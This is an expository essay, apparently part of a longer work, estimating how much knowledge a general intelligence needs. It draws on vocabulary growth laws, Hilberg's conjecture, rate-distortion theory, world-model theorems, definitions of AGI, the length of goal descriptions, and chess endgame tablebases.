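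Growth can slow without ending. The 2016 analysis includes a model in which the exponent falls to zero, but this was inevitable because the model draws its words from a finite list.

The slowdown comes from how often people use each word. Zipf's law says that the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to k^(−α). With α = 1, the hundredth most common word is a hundredth as frequent as the first. Someone who has read n words has probably met every word with a frequency above about 1/n. Those are the words with ranks up to about n^(1/α), so Heaps' law follows with β = 1/α if α is greater than 1.

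Zipf's law with an exponent near 1 holds only for common words. Petersen and colleagues found that it breaks down for words rarer than about one in 100,000, which follow a different curve. *Verifying Heaps' law* models the two ranges with Zipf exponents of 1.077 and 1.698, which correspond to Heaps exponents of about 0.93 and 0.59. As a collection grows, more of its new words come from the rare range, and the Heaps exponent falls from about 0.93 towards 0.59.

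Many of these rare words are not new knowledge. Petersen and colleagues found that they include numbers, spelling variants and scanning errors as well as technical terms and newly coined words. When they excluded words that fell below a minimum count for the year, the exponent rose from about 0.5 towards 1, so one-off errors can't explain all the growth. Some errors still get through, because a common scanning error is more likely to reach that minimum in a year with more books.

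Taken literally, Heaps' law predicts an infinite vocabulary, but *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) points out that a limited number of letters can form only a finite number of words. This limit has no practical effect, since there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ strings of up to ten letters. A more serious problem is that vocabulary can grow even in text that contains no knowledge. *There Are Fewer Facts Than Words* (Dębowski, 2022) notes that letters and spaces typed at random also produce "words" that follow a power law.

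### Hilberg's conjecture

Random typing fails a different test, because reading the first half of it doesn't help anyone predict the second half. Let I(n) be the number of bits that a reader saves in encoding the next n characters of a text by knowing the n characters before them. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's experiments on guessing letters in a way that implies

I(n) ∝ n^β, with β about 0.5.

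His evidence stopped at about 100 letters. If the growth never stopped, no model with a finite number of settings could generate human text. The benefit of learning such a model's settings grows only as the logarithm of the length of the text, because more text just makes the estimates of the same settings more precise, while power-law growth requires that there always be more to learn.

Language models have made it possible to test the conjecture on much longer texts. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, used four models to measure how many bits a passage takes to encode with and without the text before it. Across 500 historical books and 500 scientific documents, I(n) grew as a power law over three orders of magnitude, with exponents between 0.56 and 0.66 and no sign of levelling off. With an exponent of 0.6, a passage a thousand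 times longer carries about 63 times as much information about what follows. The growth weakened when the researchers shuffled chunks of the earlier text, so the order of the material matters as well as its vocabulary.

Other tests also found growth, but at different rates. One compression method gave exponents of about 0.95 and another gave about 0.8, while an earlier study with language models found values from 0.57 to 0.76. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that characters in web text were still becoming more predictable after 10,000 characters of context, though the improvement was much slower than short texts had suggested. In poems, predictability seemed to level off. Lufkin and colleagues also found that computer code and formal mathematical proofs don't follow a single power law.

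These measurements show that the earlier pages of a long document help to predict much later ones, but they are weaker evidence about how much knowledge the world contains. The models had already read an enormous amount before the test, so much of what they gained from the earlier pages was probably specific to the document. The name of a butler in chapter one helps to predict chapter thirty but is of little use in reading another book. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers an explanation of this kind, in which a reader's predictions improve slowly because the reader is still working out the "effective grammar" of the text. Lufkin and colleagues also warn that the number of bits a model saves need not equal the true value of I(n), or even bound it.

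### Facts and words

Dębowski connects these laws to knowledge through an imaginary text. Suppose someone tosses a coin infinitely many times, and each result is a fact that never changes. The text consists of statements such as "toss 17 was heads". Its author picks which toss to mention at random, choosing the k-th toss with probability proportional to k^(−α), and may repeat a fact but never contradicts an earlier statement. After n statements, the number of facts described grows roughly as n^(1/α), just as vocabulary does under Heaps' law. With α = 2, a hundred times as many statements describe about ten times as many facts.

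This text is an example of the more general theorem that gives Dębowski's paper its title. For a broad class of texts, the number of independent, permanent facts that a text describes can't grow at a faster power-law rate than the number of distinct words it uses. If each quantity grows roughly as a power of n, the exponents obey

β(facts) ≤ β(shared information) ≤ β(words),

where the shared information is what one half of a text reveals about the other. A fact that both halves describe adds about one bit to it, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because a text with few distinct words has a short statistical description, which leaves little for one half to reveal about the other.

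The result is surprising because people can combine a few words into a vast number of sentences. It applies to facts that recur in a text. The "words" are distinct strings of a length calculated from the text, and they only roughly match dictionary words.

The theorem also only prevents facts from outgrowing words. The number of words can still grow while the number of facts stays fixed. If the exponent for words is 0.8, the exponent for facts could be anything from 0 to 0.8, and Dębowski writes that nobody can be sure of its value in natural language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) offers a more mundane source for Hilberg's power law, the arbitrary shapes of words. A reader couldn't work out from any rule that the word for a dog is "dog", so each new word is itself something to learn.

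### A world bigger than the agent

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes the "big world hypothesis" from a 2024 paper by Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The hypothesis is that in many problems an agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent can't perceive the whole state of the world or store the best action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations.

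In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton argues that an agent can't model the world completely because the world contains many other agents. It can't hold a complete model of even one agent as complex as itself and still have room for everything else it knows. Building a larger agent may not help for long, because faster computers also make the rest of the world more complex. A trader with a new forecasting program, for example, soon faces other traders who have one too.

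Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, formalise the idea by simulating the agent inside its environment. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, whose infinite grid of cells can run any program. The agent is a pattern in a finite patch of the grid. However large the patch is, it has a finite number of states, so there are always behaviours the agent can't produce.

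To measure what extra capacity is worth, Lewandowski and colleagues define a goal called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

An agent scores highly on interactivity if its future behaviour is complex on its own but easy to predict from its past. Constant repetition scores almost nothing because it is simple, as does random behaviour because the past doesn't help to predict it. For an agent with a capacity of C bits, the highest possible score lies between αC and C, apart from constants, where α is a fixed fraction unrelated to Zipf's exponent. A large enough increase in capacity therefore always makes a higher score possible. An agent that seeks interactivity does worse if it ever stops learning.

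The proof covers only this goal, which rewards complexity directly. A thermostat in the same infinite grid only has to detect whether the room is too cold, and a larger memory would not improve it. The result would apply to general intelligence only if the tasks people care about rewarded capacity in the same way. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, but don't prove it.

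An agent that must keep learning doesn't necessarily need a growing memory. A taxi driver who moves to a new city every year could learn thousands of streets each time and forget the old ones. The total ever learned would grow without limit, while the amount held at any time stayed about the same. Sutton makes a similar case for constant learning, arguing that an agent should fit its approximations to the part of the world it is in rather than to the whole world.

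### The halting probability

Mathematics has an endless supply of facts even without other agents or a changing world. The clearest example is Ω, the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses eventually stops. Ω has infinitely many binary digits, and Chaitin proved that any formal theory whose theorems are all true can determine only finitely many of them.

The proof begins by supposing that we know the first n digits of Ω. We run every program in parallel, and whenever a program of ℓ bits stops, we add 2^(−ℓ) to a running total. We wait until the total reaches the number given by the n digits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running will never stop, because stopping would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω. From the n digits we can therefore work out which programs of up to n bits stop, and so everything that those programs print.

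This makes the digits almost impossible to compress. Once we have listed everything that programs of up to n bits can print, we can pick a string that is not on the list, so its complexity is greater than n. We found that string using only the n digits and some fixed instructions, so the digits must have a complexity of at least n, less a constant.

Suppose a theory has N bits of axioms and proves the first n digits of Ω. A program containing the axioms and the number n could search through all the proofs and print those digits. The program would be only slightly longer than N bits, so n can't be much larger than N. Chaitin's full result covers digits anywhere in the string, and limits the number the theory can prove to N plus a constant. To prove more digits, mathematicians would have to add roughly one bit of axioms for each.

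So no finite set of axioms implies every mathematical truth, but probably few of the missing truths are worth having. Some digits of Ω would be valuable in principle. A short program can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and it runs forever if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so enough digits of Ω would settle the conjecture. But using the digits by the procedure above is as hopelessly slow as calculating them, so even someone who was given them could use only the first few. The standard axioms of set theory fit on a page and are enough for almost all the mathematics that people do.

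### Diminishing returns

A finite agent must ignore most of what it observes, and doing so helps it learn. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, points out that an agent that treated every detail as important would never meet the same situation twice. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible black-and-white images of only 1,000 pixels. To learn that one kind of event follows another, the agent has to group different images together and ignore their differences. This works because large-scale physical behaviour often doesn't depend on small details. For example, an engineer can predict how a gas will expand without tracking its molecules. Li's wider theory, which derives language and logic from limits on energy, is much more speculative.

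Even among the details worth keeping, later ones tend to be worth less. In the Heaps example with an exponent of 0.5, about one word in 200 is new after a million words, but only one in 20,000 after 10 billion. Dębowski links this slowdown to the training of language models. If knowledge grows with an exponent of 0.8, a simple version of his theory implies that the avoidable part of a model's prediction error is inversely proportional to the 0.2th power of the amount of training text. Halving that part of the error would then take 32 times as much text. If the power were 0.095 instead of 0.2, as in one set of experiments he quotes, it would take about 1,500 times as much.

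A system can therefore need only a limited number of facts even when the supply is unlimited. Suppose that users ask a system about Dębowski's coin tosses, with the same probabilities as in his text. There are infinitely many tosses, so no finite memory can hold every answer. But the probabilities add up to 1, so if we add them starting with the most common fact, the total passes 99 per cent after a finite number of facts. A system that stores only those facts can answer more than 99 per cent of the questions it gets.

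The number of facts needed depends heavily on how quickly the probabilities fall. The table gives this number for two levels of accuracy, with each fact taking one bit.

| Zipf exponent α | Heaps exponent 1/α | Facts for 99% of questions | Facts for 99.9% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 61 | 608 |
| 1.67 | 0.6 | about 590 | about 19,000 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | about 57 million | about 570 billion |
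| 1.1 | 0.91 | about 6 × 10¹⁹ | about 6 × 10²⁹ |

With an exponent of 2, cutting the failures to a tenth takes ten times as many facts. With 1.25, it takes 10,000 times as many, and the store grows from 7 megabytes to over 70 gigabytes. With 1.1, even 99 per cent accuracy requires about 100,000 times the estimated storage capacity of a human brain. The Heaps exponents measured for words cover most of this range, and a small change in the exponent affects the result more than almost anything else in the calculation. The distribution of words may also be a poor guide to the distribution of questions people would ask a general intelligence.

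The argument assumes that every failure is equally bad, which is reasonable for a quiz but not for medicine. A doctor may see a particular rare poisoning only once in a career, but the patient's life may depend on the doctor recognising it. Suppose the probability of needing the k-th fact is proportional to 1/k², but not knowing it does k times as much harm as not knowing the first. The expected harm from the missing facts is then proportional to the sum of 1/k over all of them, which is infinite however many facts the system has stored. If there is a limit to the harm any single failure can do, the expected harm is finite, and storing enough facts can bring it below any chosen level.

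## How far does the goal decide how much must be known?

The number of facts a system should store depends on its goal, because the goal determines how much harm each missing fact could do. Let N(G, q, t) be the length in bits of the shortest program, including any data it carries, that scores at least q on goal G within t steps of computing time. Requiring a higher score can only raise N, and allowing more time can only lower it. If we specify the environment but not G, N could be almost any number, so there is no minimum to estimate.

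Suppose the environment contains a record of a billion coin tosses, which the system can't consult during the test. If the goal is to recite the first k results, N is about k bits, because almost all such sequences are incompressible. By changing k, we can set N anywhere from nearly zero to a billion bits without changing the environment. The amount of knowledge needed therefore can't be calculated from the environment alone.

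Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe the extreme case of a very complex environment that gives the agent the highest possible reward whatever it does, so even a program that does nothing is perfect. They suggest calling a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, regardless of how complex the environment is.

### Matching responses to disturbances

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control systems, showed that a goal limits how simple a system can be when it has to keep something steady. In each round of a game he imagined, a disturbance occurs, a regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. Ashby assumed that if the regulator always gave the same response, each disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Suppose there are 16 disturbances and 4 responses. Any given outcome can then result from at most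 4 disturbances, one for each response, so the regulator can't reduce the number of outcomes below 4.

Ashby called the number of possibilities, or its base-2 logarithm, *variety*. In bits, his law of requisite variety is

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

In the example, the regulator has 2 bits of responses for 4 bits of disturbances, which leaves 2 bits of outcomes. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference entry, also subtracts a term for buffering, which removes some variety before the regulator has to act. Thick walls, for example, even out changes in the weather, so a house's heating has fewer to deal with.

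The goal determines how many outcomes are acceptable. If only one is acceptable, the regulator needs 16 responses. If any of four is acceptable, it may need only 4, and if all of them are, no regulation is needed.

The law limits the range of responses, not the amount of stored knowledge. A regulator with 16 responses also needs a way to match each one to the right disturbance. If the pairing is arbitrary, storing it takes about 44 bits for 16 disturbances and over 18 million bits for a million. But if the right response is always an equal and opposite push, one line of code is enough for any number of disturbances.

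### What a bit of observation can achieve

A regulator also has to find out which disturbance has occurred. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a limit on how much this information can help. They look at how far a controller can reduce the entropy of a system, meaning the uncertainty about its state. They point out that control takes more than low entropy, but that nobody can control a system without limiting its entropy. Their result is

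ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

Here ΔH(closed) is the reduction in the system's entropy by a controller that observes the system, and ΔH(open) is the most that a controller can achieve without observing it. I(X; C) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits of information that the controller's state gives about the system's state. Each bit of observation therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

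In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, a system is in one of two states, and a controller can either leave it alone or flip it. The system could be a switch that is equally likely to be on or off. Without a sensor, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty about the switch's state. With a perfect sensor, it gains 1 bit of information and can always turn the switch off, which removes 1 bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, a reading provides only about 0.53 bits. If the controller acts on its readings, the switch ends up off nine times in ten, and the entropy falls by the same 0.53 bits.

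The controller needs this information only because of the actions available to it. If it had a button that turned the switch off regardless of its position, it would not need to check the position.

Touchette and Lloyd also apply the bound to chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly. If the uncertainty about a system's position doubles at every step, a controller needs at least 1 bit of observation per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. Over a million steps this comes to at least a million bits, but the controller can forget each bit as soon as it has acted. The bound thus limits the flow of information into a controller, and little can be inferred from it about how much the controller must store. It is also a limit on a single control step, as *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) explains. The review also mentions later work by Delvenne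 and Sandberg that extends the analysis to other measures of cost.

### How many errors the goal allows

For stored knowledge, the trade-off between bits and performance is the subject of rate-distortion theory, which Shannon founded. Let X be the truth and Y what the system would answer. A *distortion* measure says how bad it is to answer Y when the truth is X, and this is where the goal comes in. The rate-distortion function is

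R(D) = the minimum of I(X; Y),

taken over all ways of producing answers whose average distortion is at most D. It gives the fewest bits about the truth that a system can hold and still keep its average error within D.

Suppose there are a billion independent facts, each equally likely to be a yes or a no, and the distortion is the share of wrong answers. If every answer must be right, the system needs 10⁹ bits. If a share D may be wrong, it needs

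10⁹ × [1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)] bits.

When D = 0.1, the bracketed term is about 0.53, the same as for the unreliable sensor, so the system needs about 5.3 × 10⁸ bits.

| Wrong answers allowed | All the facts matter | Only 1% of the facts matter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 million bits (125 megabytes) | 10 million bits |
| 1% | 919 million bits | 9.2 million bits |
| 5% | 714 million bits | 7.1 million bits |
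| 10% | 531 million bits (66 megabytes) | 5.3 million bits |
| 25% | 189 million bits | 1.9 million bits |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The theory shows that 531 million bits are enough to get 90 per cent of the facts right, because a code can spread its errors over many facts. The obvious method, storing 80 per cent of the facts and guessing the rest, takes 800 million. For example, one bit can record whether most of three facts are yes or no. Giving that answer to all three questions is right 75 per cent of the time, while using the bit to store one fact and guessing the other two is right only 67 per cent of the time. Codes for longer blocks of facts come closer to the limit.

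Relevance matters more than accuracy in this example. Allowing 10 per cent of answers to be wrong nearly halves the number of bits, while a goal that depends on only 1 per cent of the facts divides the number by a hundred. The figures in the right-hand column hold only if nobody asks about the other 99 per cent, or nobody minds what the system answers. A system that must recognise which questions it can answer also has to know which facts it holds. That takes almost no extra information if the facts are all about chemistry, but if they are scattered at random among the billion, listing which ones they are takes about 81 million bits, eight times as much as the facts themselves.

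Real facts are not independent. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird can guess that it has feathers, so a realistic body of knowledge would take fewer bits than this. The distortion measure can also weight serious errors more heavily.

### Choosing what to learn

*Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) applies rate-distortion theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The usual aim is to find the best action, but in a complex environment that may take more information than the agent can gather in a reasonable time. Finding an action that is good enough takes less information.

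Suppose an agent faces 1,024 slot machines, and every ranking of them is equally likely. Identifying the best machine takes 10 bits of information. If any of the best 256 will do, the agent needs only 2 bits, because the other 8 would only distinguish between acceptable machines. In general, if a fraction f of the options is acceptable, the agent needs about log₂(1/f) bits.

Arumugam and Van Roy's agent sets its own target as it learns. At each step it looks for the target action A that minimises

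I(environment; A) + β × (average squared shortfall in reward),

where the first term is the number of bits about the environment needed to identify A, and the shortfall is how much less A earns than the best action. The designer sets β, the price of falling short. If β is near zero, the agent acts at random, since knowing nothing costs nothing. If β is very large, it aims for the best action.

They also prove a limit on the total reward the agent loses. The limit has two parts. The first covers the reward lost while learning, and grows with the square root of the number of bits in the target. The second covers the reward the agent keeps losing because it aims for less than the best. An easier target reduces the first part and may increase the second.

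In simulations with as many as 250 slot machines, agents with intermediate values of β settled on good machines sooner than an agent that always aimed for the best machine could find it. With some values of β, agents even found the best machine faster than Thompson sampling, the standard method. The theory covers only problems in which actions have no delayed consequences, so it leaves out planning.

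### Goals that take many steps

Planning seems to require knowledge of how the world works, but researchers have long disagreed about this. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must contain a model of the world if it reliably achieves many different goals that take several steps.

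The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions to choose from and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and a *world model* is a set of estimates of these probabilities. A goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state eventually or on the next step. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for that goal.

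The proof recovers the model from the bets the agent chooses. Suppose we want to know how often a worn button opens a door. We ask the agent to press it 100 times and let it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The agent must commit to one with its first action. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches at around k = 70, the probability that a press opens the door must be about 0.7. We can get a complete model by repeating this for every state, action and result, without looking inside the agent.

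If the true probability is P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an event with a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent is perfect and its goals have 101 steps, and at most 0.007 if they have 10,001 steps. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same 0.07 bound if it does so on goals of 1,001 steps. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound for a perfect agent at 101 steps is about 0.0045, over four times the probability itself. An agent with a limited horizon can therefore ignore many rare events.

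The theorem doesn't apply to one-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that only has to achieve goals on its next move can be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. It needs to know which button is more likely to work, but not whether that button works 60 or 95 per cent of the time, because it would make the same choice either way.

The theorem also implies a lower bound on the agent's complexity. A short, fixed program can extract the model from any such agent, so

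K(recovered model) ≤ K(agent) + c,

where c covers that program and its settings. An agent in an environment with a million unrelated probabilities must contain at least a rough version of all of them. But if the environment follows a few simple rules, as a board game does, the model is short and so is the bound. The growth with n is also slow. Goals a hundred times as long make the error ten times smaller, which adds only about 3.3 bits to each probability.

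Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that did well on average, and the model's error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

Real agents can't see the whole state of the world, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, though the model is less accurate for random agents and δ must be below one half. The paper also shows that an agent needs far fewer skills than the original theorem assumed, because goals that combine only two alternatives are enough. The theorem still assumes that the environment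 is finite and its probabilities are fixed. Neither assumption suits a world that contains other learning agents, which is one of the concerns behind the big world hypothesis.

Another objection concerns the word "contain". Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that an agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They criticize an older result more harshly, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite for the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. In their view, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator responds in a fixed way to each state. A regulator that always does the same thing would then count as a model.

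The model covers everything only because the goals do, since the proof needs a goal about each transition it recovers. This is the most important qualification when estimating how much an agent must know. A delivery robot that never has to open a window doesn't need to know how windows work. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise says that a model should capture only the properties that matter for its purpose.

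A goal can also require knowing more than these probabilities. Suppose two lights always change together, and either could be controlling the other. An agent that only has to bring about certain combinations of lights can plan without knowing which light is in control, but it has to know if someone might rewire one of them. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one on causal models to conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment.

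### What definitions of general intelligence require

A definition of general intelligence is itself a goal, and the leading definitions demand very different kinds of knowledge. Legg and Hutter's is the broadest. They score an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect there. AIXI, which weights environments in much the same way, has the highest possible score. The chess computer Deep Blue, which can do only one thing, scores below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

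Knowing facts about our world adds almost nothing to a score on this measure. A quiz on a particular set of a million independent yes-or-no facts has a complexity of about a million bits, so knowing all the answers in advance adds at most about 2^(−1,000,000) to the score. The score depends mainly on the ability to find simple patterns. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score especially well, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

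An agent needs only finite knowledge to reach any score below the maximum. Hibbard (2008) notes in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. Rewards far in the future also add little, because the total reward is bounded. A finite table of what to do in those environments, up to some last cycle, therefore comes as close to AIXI's score as we like, though it would be enormous.

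Hibbard mainly argues that the choice of universal computer is as easy to rig here as it is for Kolmogorov complexity. For any environment, he constructs a computer that gives it half of the possible weight and all the others together almost none. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue is close to the top of the scale, and knowledge of chess is nearly all that intelligence requires. He also proves a no-free-lunch result, in which every agent gets the same score and knowledge is worthless if equal weight goes to all environments that have the same number of states and never return to an earlier state. He proposes using environments written in an ordinary programming language, with upper and lower limits on their length.

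The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence on a single universal scale. He argues that any measure has to specify a range of tasks, and that for now the only one we can sensibly use is the range that matters to people. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, a system's score is proportional to

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

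Priors are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples leave out.

Stored knowledge lowers a system's score on Chollet's measure of intelligence. Suppose the shortest adequate solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. One system starts with 200 of those bits and needs 300 bits of experience, so the denominator of its score is 0.5. Another starts with 800 and needs 100, so its denominator is 0.9. If the generalisation difficulty is the same, the first system scores 1.8 times as high, although both end up with the same skill. Irrelevant knowledge makes almost no difference. Chollet's ideal test assumes only what people seem to be born with, such as basic expectations about objects, other agents,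 small numbers and space. It would have no questions that depend on language or schooling.

By contrast, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues test for knowledge directly in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their test has ten equally weighted parts, based on a standard psychological theory of human abilities. One part is general knowledge, divided equally between common sense, science, social science, history and culture. The sample questions include what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete and what the Congress of Vienna was trying to achieve. Other parts also rely on things people learn, such as spelling and calculus.

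GPT-4, from 2023, got 8 of the 10 points for general knowledge but only 27 per cent overall. GPT-5, from 2025, got 9 points and 57 per cent. Neither got any points for storing new long-term memories. By this definition, both models had most of the general knowledge they needed and mainly lacked other abilities.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises the equal weights. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed and nothing on memory gains as many points as one with those scores reversed, but a system that can't retain anything new seems to lack something essential. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100 per cent, so the weights affect only how close to AGI a system seems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for specifying exactly whom the system must match, but finds it unclear whether performance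 with the help of prompts is enough. The answer affects any estimate in bits, because a prompt can supply knowledge the system doesn't hold.

Hendrycks and colleagues set their standard for AGI at one educated person, and exclude the combined knowledge of all such people and the specialised know-how of paid work. Other definitions require a system to do most paid jobs, which could take far more knowledge. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, someone who learned constantly through 40 years of 2,000 working hours would take in about 3 × 10⁹ bits. A thousand occupations with nothing in common would then require at most about 3 × 10¹² bits, or 360 gigabytes. The true figure should be much lower, since occupations share a lot of knowledge and few people learn constantly. A system that can look things up at work, as people do, would need to store even less, but its knowledge would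 have to be updated as laws, products and customers change.

### How long is the description of a goal?

So far the goal has come from outside the system. AIXI's definition is short partly because it leaves the goal out, and someone or something else must work out what to reward. If a system's definition has to include its goal, the description of the goal makes the definition longer.

Suppose we have a general agent that accepts any goal as an input. Adding a goal G gives a complete system with

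K(system) ≤ K(agent) + K(G) + c.

The goal also sets a lower bound. If a short program can compute the goal from the system, the system can't be much simpler than the goal. "Fill as much memory as possible with zeros" takes a few hundred bits to specify, while a list of a billion independent preferences takes a billion.

A forum user estimated that a program that searches for any superintelligence would take less than a megabyte. Another objected that checking for a friendly one, whose goals agree with human values, could need a far longer program. The first user agreed, and suggested that the total information in all human brains was an upper limit, though it could probably be compressed a lot. If each person has acquired at most 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, as Cook's method implies, eight billion people have at most about 2.4 × 10²⁰ bits, or 30 exabytes, which is 30 trillion times the estimate for the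 search program.

A third user replied that even this isn't a valid upper limit, because the information in everyone's brains doesn't include a rule for turning it into a goal. Such a rule would have to cover, for example, what to do when people disagree or when someone wants something only because of a mistake. The user argued that the limit should therefore be the information in the brains plus the length of a definition of "friendly". The first user suggested leaving the definition to simulated people, who could do the research themselves. The third answered that this was an optimistic prediction about what people can achieve, and proved nothing about the length of the program.

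Another participant pointed out that a friendly system could start with enough information to recognise human beings and then learn their preferences by observing them, so it would not need to start with the contents of anyone's brain. The relevant quantity is then K(G | people) rather than K(G). K(G | people) is the length of the goal's description for a system that can consult people as an external store. It could be far smaller than K(G), but the description must still specify who counts as a person and how to infer what they want.

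The information about people's preferences must then come from data. A yes-or-no judgement carries at most 1 bit, so conveying a million bits of preferences through these judgements alone would take at least a million of them. A written explanation could convey more, but only to a system that already understands language.

One forum user mentioned the idea that the universe might have a description of under 1,000 bits, in which case the output of a very short program would contain people's values. Another replied that this description doesn't specify where in the universe to find them. Specifying one of 10¹²⁰ locations would add about 400 bits, and the system would also need a rule for reading values from what it found there. The program would still be short, but it would have to simulate the entire history of the universe before it could determine what to do.

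The amount that must be known also depends on how exact the goal has to be. If a fraction f of all possible goals is acceptable, selecting one takes about log₂(1/f) bits, as with the slot machines. If one goal in 2^1,000 is acceptable, 1,000 bits are enough, but if only one in 2^1,000,000,000 is, it takes a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Nobody has a reliable estimate of f for human values or, as one participant complained, a satisfactory way to combine the wishes of people who want different things.

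## Why does the same knowledge take different amounts of memory?

In N(G, q, t), the time limit t can matter as much as the goal. A program that must answer immediately has to store its answers, or something close to them, while a program with plenty of time can work them out from a few rules. Chess endings show how large the difference can be, because programmers have solved every ending with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, and we know how much memory the solutions take.

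### Perfect play in chess endings

The rules of chess already determine how to win every won position and avoid losing any drawn one. A program of a few kilobytes can hold those rules and instructions to try every line of play to the end. It needs little working memory because it follows one line at a time, but it is far too slow to be practical. With ten legal moves per turn, looking 20 half-moves ahead (ten moves by each player) means checking 10²⁰ lines. On the best hardware, the chess program Stockfish can search over 500 million positions per second, and at that speed the search would take more than 6,000 years. Some endings last much longer than 20 half-moves. In the longest seven-piece ending, the defender can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture, according to revoof in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

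It is much faster to work backwards and keep the results. We list every checkmate, then every position from which a player can give checkmate, then every position where the opponent can't avoid one of those, and so on. Positions that this process never reaches are draws. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man used this method to complete the Syzygy tables in 2018, after five months of computing on two machines, one with 384 processor threads. The tables cover about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ seven-piece positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. They compress well because similar positions often have the same result.

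Another set of seven-piece tables, called Lomonosov, takes about 140 terabytes, though revoof puts it at 100. The Lomonosov tables give the number of moves to checkmate, whereas the Syzygy tables give the result and the distance to the next capture or pawn move. Chess Programming Wiki's *Syzygy Bases* shows that the results and the distances take up almost equal space. The Syzygy tables omit the distances for one player, which a program can recover by looking one move ahead.

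Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw if fifty moves pass without a capture or pawn move. The smaller Syzygy tables take this rule into account, while a player who follows the shortest route to checkmate may give the opponent a chance to claim a draw. The Syzygy tables are therefore better for tournament play, though they don't always lead to the quickest win.

Tables also grow quickly with the number of pieces. The Syzygy tables take 26 kilobytes for three pieces, 4.3 megabytes for four, 980 megabytes for five and 160 gigabytes for six. Eight pieces would take an estimated 2 petabytes, over a hundred times as much as seven. The program that contains only the rules is the same length for any number of pieces.

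A neural network can also store knowledge of chess. Stockfish combines search with a network that estimates which side is better placed. In openSUSE's *stockfish* package for version 16.1, the compressed source code takes 173 kilobytes and the two networks about 66 megabytes. The network in Stockfish 18 takes 108 megabytes. Such a network can evaluate any position, including those with all 32 pieces, but it can be wrong. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) draws the same contrast between engines, which find strong moves in any position but mostly without guarantees, and tables, which give perfect moves in positions with few pieces.

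| Form of knowledge | Size | Time to use it | Quality of play in seven-piece endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and exhaustive search | a few kilobytes | impossibly long for the longest wins | perfect |
| Syzygy tables | 18.4 terabytes | a few look-ups per move | always gets the best result, but not always by the quickest route |
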